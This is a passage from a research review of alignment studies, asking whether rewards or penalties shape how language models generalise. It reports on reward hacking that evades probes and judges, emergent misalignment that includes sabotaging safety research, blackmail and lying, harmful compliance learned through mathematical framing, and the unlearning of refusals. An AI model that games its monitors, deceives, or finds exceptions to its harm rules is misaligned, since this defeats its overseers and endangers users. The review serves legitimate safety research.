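Wong and colleagues tried to improve the monitors on two other tasks. In a medical chat task, the model earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In a biography task, the scoring gave so much weight to detail that the model invented facts. The researchers lowered the threshold for flagging an answer and replaced some of the hardest problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge and, for probes, switched from penalties to screening.

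In medical chat, these changes reduced hacking by 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, down to the level of a model trained without the flaw. In the biography task, the original judge had not reduced hacking, but the improved judge eliminated it, a drop of 86 points. The improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. This probe had detected 68 percent of invented facts in its own training data but only about 30 percent of the hacks that emerged. Screening and easier problems, which had helped elsewhere, made it slightly less effective.

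A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Four language models judged a fixed set of answers about equally well, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training and generally allowed less hacking. Simulated monitors with random errors also did at least as well as real monitors of similar accuracy, as the findings on systematic errors would suggest. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance.

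### How much of the failure comes from the reward

The two November studies may be compatible because they treat accepted answers differently. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, a hack that the monitor misses still earns the full task reward, whereas NOPO never rewards an accepted answer directly. If that reward causes most of the harm, penalties could fail in Wong and colleagues' setup but work in NOPO. Neither study tested this explanation.

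Several of the failures fit this explanation. Wong and colleagues report that the model took up hacking despite weak penalties, without first learning to avoid detection. Perfect screening never penalised or rewarded a hack, so the failure there probably came from rewards for other answers that replaced the tests. Ward and colleagues' second hack also spread because it was still earning reward.

Xu and colleagues' measurements support this. After training on CodeContests, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from 20.7 to 16.6 percent with NOPO but rose with GRPO, which rewards every answer that passes the tests. Combined with the pass@1 figures, this implies that under GRPO, wrong but accepted answers rose from about 6.5 percent of all the model's answers to more than 9.7 percent. Correct answers rose by much more, from 25 to 37 percent.

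Removing the rewards may also protect a model less than it seems to, because rewards alone and penalties alone have the same average effect on fresh samples. Either way, a hack that the judge misses gains probability. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.20 and an undetected hack with probability 0.05, and the judge rejects everything else. Plain penalties raise the hack's logit by an average of 0.05 × 0.75, or about 0.04, per sample, as much as rewards would. NOPO's factor shrinks this increase but does not reverse it.

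Two details of Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that rewards for wrong answers were not GRPO's main problem. First, NOPO's advantage was largest on CodeContests, where only about a fifth of accepted answers were wrong, and smaller on TACO and ZebraLogic. If those rewards were the main problem, the advantage should have been largest where most accepted answers were wrong. Second, removing the small reward from Weighted-REINFORCE barely changed pass@16 on TACO, which went from 18.6 to 18.4 percent. NOPO, which also weights the penalties differently, reached 19.5 percent.

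Sampling could also explain the gap between NOPO and GRPO. Xu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely tokens, which adds to the narrowing effect of rewards and the widening effect of penalties. This alone could give GRPO the better pass@1 and NOPO the better pass@16, even with a perfect judge. Running both methods with the full set of tests would show how much of the gap comes from the judge's mistakes.

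The two methods treat a rare accepted answer differently. If one answer in 16 passes, GRPO gives it a score of +3.9 after dividing by the standard deviation, and directly raises its probability. NOPO does nothing to that answer and gives each of the other 15 a penalty with a weight of 1/16. Newly discovered hacks and newly discovered correct solutions should therefore both spread more slowly under NOPO.

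Some failures come from the penalties themselves. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, a very sensitive probe often flagged honest answers and the model never hacked, so no hack earned a reward. Training against the penalty still lowered the probe's detection rate on a separate set of hacks from 89 to 48 percent.

A direct experiment would use NOPO on Wong and colleagues' programming problems, where one trick can defeat the tests on every problem. If hacking still spread, penalties on honest failures would be enough to make the hack more likely, so the reward could not be the whole cause.

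## Whether breadth depends on the sign of the signal or on its content

The third point of disagreement is how far a signal's effects spread. The arithmetic of a single update gives no reason to expect rewards to spread more widely than penalties, because a small penalty affects the same prompts as a small reward for the same response. This holds even though some of the best-known cases in which training changed a language model's general character used only rewarded examples. If real training works like a single update, how far a signal spreads should depend on which responses it applies to and how the model represents them. Some rewards should then change a model broadly while others change little beyond the training examples, and experiments have produced both results.

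### Insecure code that changed a model's character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests paired with insecure code. The user hadn't asked for security flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Every example made insecure code more likely, so the training used no penalties. The model also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other ways.

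A control experiment kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned on the same tests. Both versions rewarded the same code, so neither the sign of the signal nor the rewarded text can explain the difference. Betley and colleagues hypothesize that hidden flaws nobody asked for suggest bad intentions, while insecure code requested for a class does not.

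Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured where emergent misalignment spreads. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation), fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one of the twelve combinations, and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment spread easily between topics but less easily between tasks. For example, a model that had learned to tutor harmfully in one subject also did so in others. All of this training rewarded harmful answers, so the differences in how far misalignment spread must have come from the content. Some prompts also leave less room for harm, since it is hard to write a summary of a mathematical passage that is both dangerous and coherent.

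### Learning to cheat without becoming malicious

MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2025 that reinforcement learning can cause emergent misalignment too. They first trained a model on documents that described reward hacks, then on programming tasks where it could use them. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. Inoculation prompting changes what cheating implies about the model, but cheating is still rewarded.

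Cheating doesn't always spread this way. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on programming tasks with flawed scoring. They tested it on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so the model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, its cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. But the model almost never expressed extremist views, encouraged harm or called for AI to rule over people.

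The prior documents could explain the different results, because gpt-oss-20b received none before this training. The documents may have led MacDiarmid and colleagues' model to associate cheating with a bad character. The two studies also used different models and tasks. And Khursheed and colleagues' test for broad misalignment consisted of eight questions, each asked 25 times, so it could easily miss a rate below 1 percent. On another test, which tempts a model to blackmail someone or leak confidential documents, the model took harmful actions slightly more often after it learned to cheat.

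### Good behaviour that spread from health to programming

Good behaviour can also spread. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI. The researchers generated conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 domains. Each conversation had its own criteria for scoring the model's answer. These conversations made up 5 percent of the data in a reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the rest. A comparison model trained with the same amount of compute on the standard mixture alone.

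The trait-trained model did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 evaluations that differed from the training data. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

In another run, the 5 percent consisted only of conversations about health. This model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, with an average gain of 11.3 points. On programming tasks that reward cheating, its score for behaving honestly rose from 0.14 to 0.40. This goes further than the pattern Askin and colleagues found, since programming differs from a conversation about health in both topic and task. But on a general test of misalignment, the gain of 3.7 points was small enough to be due to chance.

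A third run shows that the breadth came from rewarding the traits, not from rewarding good answers in general. It used the same conversations as the main run but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits had significantly improved results on seven of them.

But the experiment doesn't isolate positive signals, because the criteria also listed failures to avoid, and answers with below-average scores probably received penalties, as in GRPO. Some of the improvement came from extra caution. The trait-trained model refused 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 percent for the other model. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

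The change also held up under further training. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice, its score on the general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning of any kind might have given some protection, so this comparison can't show how much the traits contributed.

### Ten thousand good examples with little effect

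Rewarded examples of good behaviour can also have surprisingly little effect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which Anthropic's model Claude has a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They generated similar scenarios and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option. For a second dataset, they added instructions telling the model to discuss its ethics and values, then removed the instructions before training. A third dataset contained conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice.

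| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

All of these datasets used positive examples, but their effects differed enormously. The advice conversations worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger, even though the larger one closely resembled the test. The advice had almost no effect when the researchers left out a step (last row) in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values Claude should have.

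The advice also had broader effects. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did better than the models trained on either size of the temptation dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios like those in the test, almost never used blackmail, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Rewards can therefore produce narrow suppression, which the first view attributes to penalties.

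Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour works better than demonstrating it, but the reasons may have helped partly by making the examples less familiar to the model. The first 10,000 transcripts were the model's own answers after screening, and it already behaved well most of the time, so they contained little that was new to it. The added instructions and the final rewrite produced answers that the model would rarely have written by itself. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model more when the text is unlikely under that model. Testing whether unfamiliarity explains part of the result would require training on answers that are equally unfamiliar but contain no ethical reasoning.

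### Rewarding an answer in one context and penalising it in another

Khursheed and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-20b on both signals at once. Each step included 16 harmful requests in two forms, one in plain language and one rewritten as a mathematics problem. A judge rated how fully each answer fulfilled the request. This rating counted as a reward for requests in mathematical form and as a penalty for those in plain language.

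After 60 steps, the model gave harmful answers to 82 percent of new requests in mathematical form, up from 8 percent. On the same requests in plain language, the rate barely rose. The researchers also tried three forms that never appeared in training. Harmful answers rose somewhat when the request was a programming task, but barely when it was a scene in a story or began with "Hypothetically".

The penalties may have contributed less to this result than it appears. Before training, the model never gave a harmful answer to the plain test requests. Because the researchers used GRPO, the penalties would have had no effect as long as the model refused every plain request and the judge scored the refusals alike. They would have mattered only once the model began to show the new behaviour on plain requests.

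The results for stories and hypothetical questions have two possible explanations. The effect of the reward may never have spread to those forms, or the penalties on plain requests may have discouraged harmful answers there too. All six reward schemes that Khursheed and colleagues describe discouraged harmful answers to plain requests, so none of them shows how far the effect of the reward would have spread by itself.

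Some effects spread beyond the rewarded context. In the test involving blackmail and leaks, every model that went through this training took harmful actions more often. The original gpt-oss-20b also became more likely to lie under pressure.

Some of the models had first learned to follow a written constitution that included a rule against causing harm. This training slowed the change. After 60 steps, they gave harmful answers to 60 percent of the mathematical requests, and by 120 steps they had nearly caught up with the original model. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for instance because an improvised knife is "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was 34 percent. The models trained on the constitution could still state the rule, but the reward had taught them an exception to it.

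Rewards for following the constitution also had limited reach. In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues mixed questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, into the training on flawed programming tasks. A judge rewarded answers that followed the rules. The models learned to cheat at programming as often as they did without these questions.

### Context-dependent behaviour without penalties

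Training can tie a behaviour to a context without penalties. Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment, and after each one some misalignment remained in contexts that resembled the original training. Their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so every signal was positive.

The first remedy is to mix harmful data with harmless data. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20 percent were fish dishes containing poison, and the rest were ordinary dishes without fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned.

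Another experiment trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of standard questions. But when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, the rate was 25 percent. A developer who ran only the standard questions would have concluded that the chat examples had solved the problem.

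The second remedy, training on good examples afterwards, worked better. After 10,000 examples of ordinary chat, the rate with the Python prompt was 0.41 percent, still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

The third is inoculation prompting. When GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", it later behaved well when given no instruction. But some harmless instructions, including one to be truthful, led it to give misaligned answers. The same instructions had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1.

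Rewards alone can teach a model to behave differently in different contexts. Rewarding a good answer in an ordinary chat makes bad answers less likely there, but may hardly change the parameters that produce bad answers in response to code. Rewarding different behaviour in two contexts can therefore have much the same effect as using a reward and a penalty.

Tests of breadth therefore need to include the training context. Dubiński and colleagues knew which cues to try because they had built the datasets, but a developer who doesn't know that harmful examples got into the training data would have to guess.

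### Differences other than the sign

These experiments differ in several ways, including the training method, which makes it hard to compare rewards with penalties. Supervised fine-tuning on insecure code that the model hadn't written caused broad misalignment. Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens answers the model already gives, and those answers may fit its existing character more easily.

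Dubiński and colleagues found some support for this idea when they used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When tested with the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6 percent of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6 percent if another model had written them. In tests on two other models, misalignment increased as the training text became less likely under the model being trained. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues' result and the OpenAI experiment show that reinforcement learning can also have broad effects. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that the OpenAI experiment needed no preparatory training on documents.

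Variety in the training data also matters. Anthropic's scenarios about resisting temptation all had the same structure, whereas its advice conversations drew on different sections of the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues also substantially reduced misbehaviour in agents with small additions to an existing set of training chats. They listed tools in the prompts that the model didn't need for the requests, and made the standing instructions more varied. But the topics don't have to vary, because training on health alone had broad effects.

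The evidence is mixed on whether giving a model reasons for its rules helps it keep to them. Khursheed and colleagues trained models on three constitutions with the same rules. One gave no reasons, one said the model must follow the rules because they were in its constitution, and one based the other rules on American interests. The three models were about equally easy to corrupt. But Li and colleagues found that models were less likely to reinterpret their rules when a document explained the values behind them.

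The results may be compatible, because Khursheed and colleagues compared different reasons for the same rules, rather than examples with and without reasoning. All three models learned from answers written by a model that was told to consider its constitution as it reasoned. National interest may also be a weak reason to avoid harm. Each constitution had only one run of this initial training, so small differences could have gone unnoticed.

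A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from a reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with simple agents that find objects in mazes. When an agent had been rewarded for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, its preferences among new objects usually depended more on shape than on colour. If a second stage of training rewarded a different object, some preference for the first one remained, and reversing the two stages could change the final preferences. These agents aren't language models, but they all learned from the same kind of reward, and what they learned depended on which features stood out and on their earlier training.

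### The closest comparison of rewards and penalties

A controlled test would reward a set of responses in one run, penalise the same responses to the same prompts in another, and measure both models on unrelated tasks. A search found no such experiment. The closest match is *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues tried to make two models comply with requests they normally refuse. They penalised the models' own refusals with NPO in one set of runs and fine-tuned the models on compliant answers from other models in the other. They applied each method separately to requests about cybersecurity and to a broader group they called "safety", then measured refusals in seven domains.

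In every run, refusals in the trained domain fell by 57 to 85 percentage points. The table shows the average fall across the other six domains, also in percentage points.

| Model | Trained domain | Penalising refusals | Rewarding compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Cybersecurity | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Cybersecurity | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Safety | 28.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Safety | 31.7 | 41.5 |

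Training on safety instead of cybersecurity made the effect on other domains four to eleven times as large, while switching from penalties to rewards changed it by less than a third. Penalties alone can therefore change a model's behaviour broadly, but here how broadly it changed depended far more on the subject of the training than on whether the training used penalties or rewards.

The likely reason is how the models represent these requests. Mushtaq and colleagues measured how similar the domains' representations were in an early layer of Mistral before training. Cybersecurity mainly resembled safety, while safety overlapped with all the other domains. Compliance spread in the same pattern. This similarity is the middle factor in Ren and Sutherland's formula.

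The comparison has weaknesses. The penalised and rewarded texts came from different models, and NPO's training signal weakens as a refusal becomes rarer, while fine-tuning's does not. When Qwen trained on compliant answers about safety, its score on a general knowledge test fell by 6 points, compared with 0.2 points under penalties, so part of the wider effect of rewards may have been damage to the model. The tests also counted only refusals, and a model that refuses less often hasn't necessarily become deceptive or malicious.

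One run also showed the substitution that the first view predicts. When the researchers penalised Qwen's refusals about safety while training only a small set of added parameters, the model began to write its refusals as computer code. It complied only after they trained all of its parameters.

Rewards partly contained the spread when Mushtaq and colleagues repeated the safety experiment while rewarding refusals in the other domains. With penalties alone, Mistral's refusal rate for cybersecurity had fallen from 67 to 10 percent, and adding the rewards raised it to 69.5 percent. For questions involving bias, the rate had fallen from 96.5 to 39.5 percent, and the rewards raised it only to 56.5 percent.

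Askin and colleagues compared two training methods by using a misaligned model to teach a student model on harmless prompts. In supervised fine-tuning, the student copied the teacher's answers. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher scored each token, so the training included penalties. Both methods made the student misaligned, but distillation did so more strongly. With either method, misalignment was strongest on the tasks where the teacher was misaligned. Changing the prompts altered how much misalignment the student picked up, but the teacher still determined where it was strongest. Distillation also rewards tokens that the teacher prefers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the penalties. But it does show that a student can acquire the teacher's disposition through distillation without training on any text the teacher wrote.
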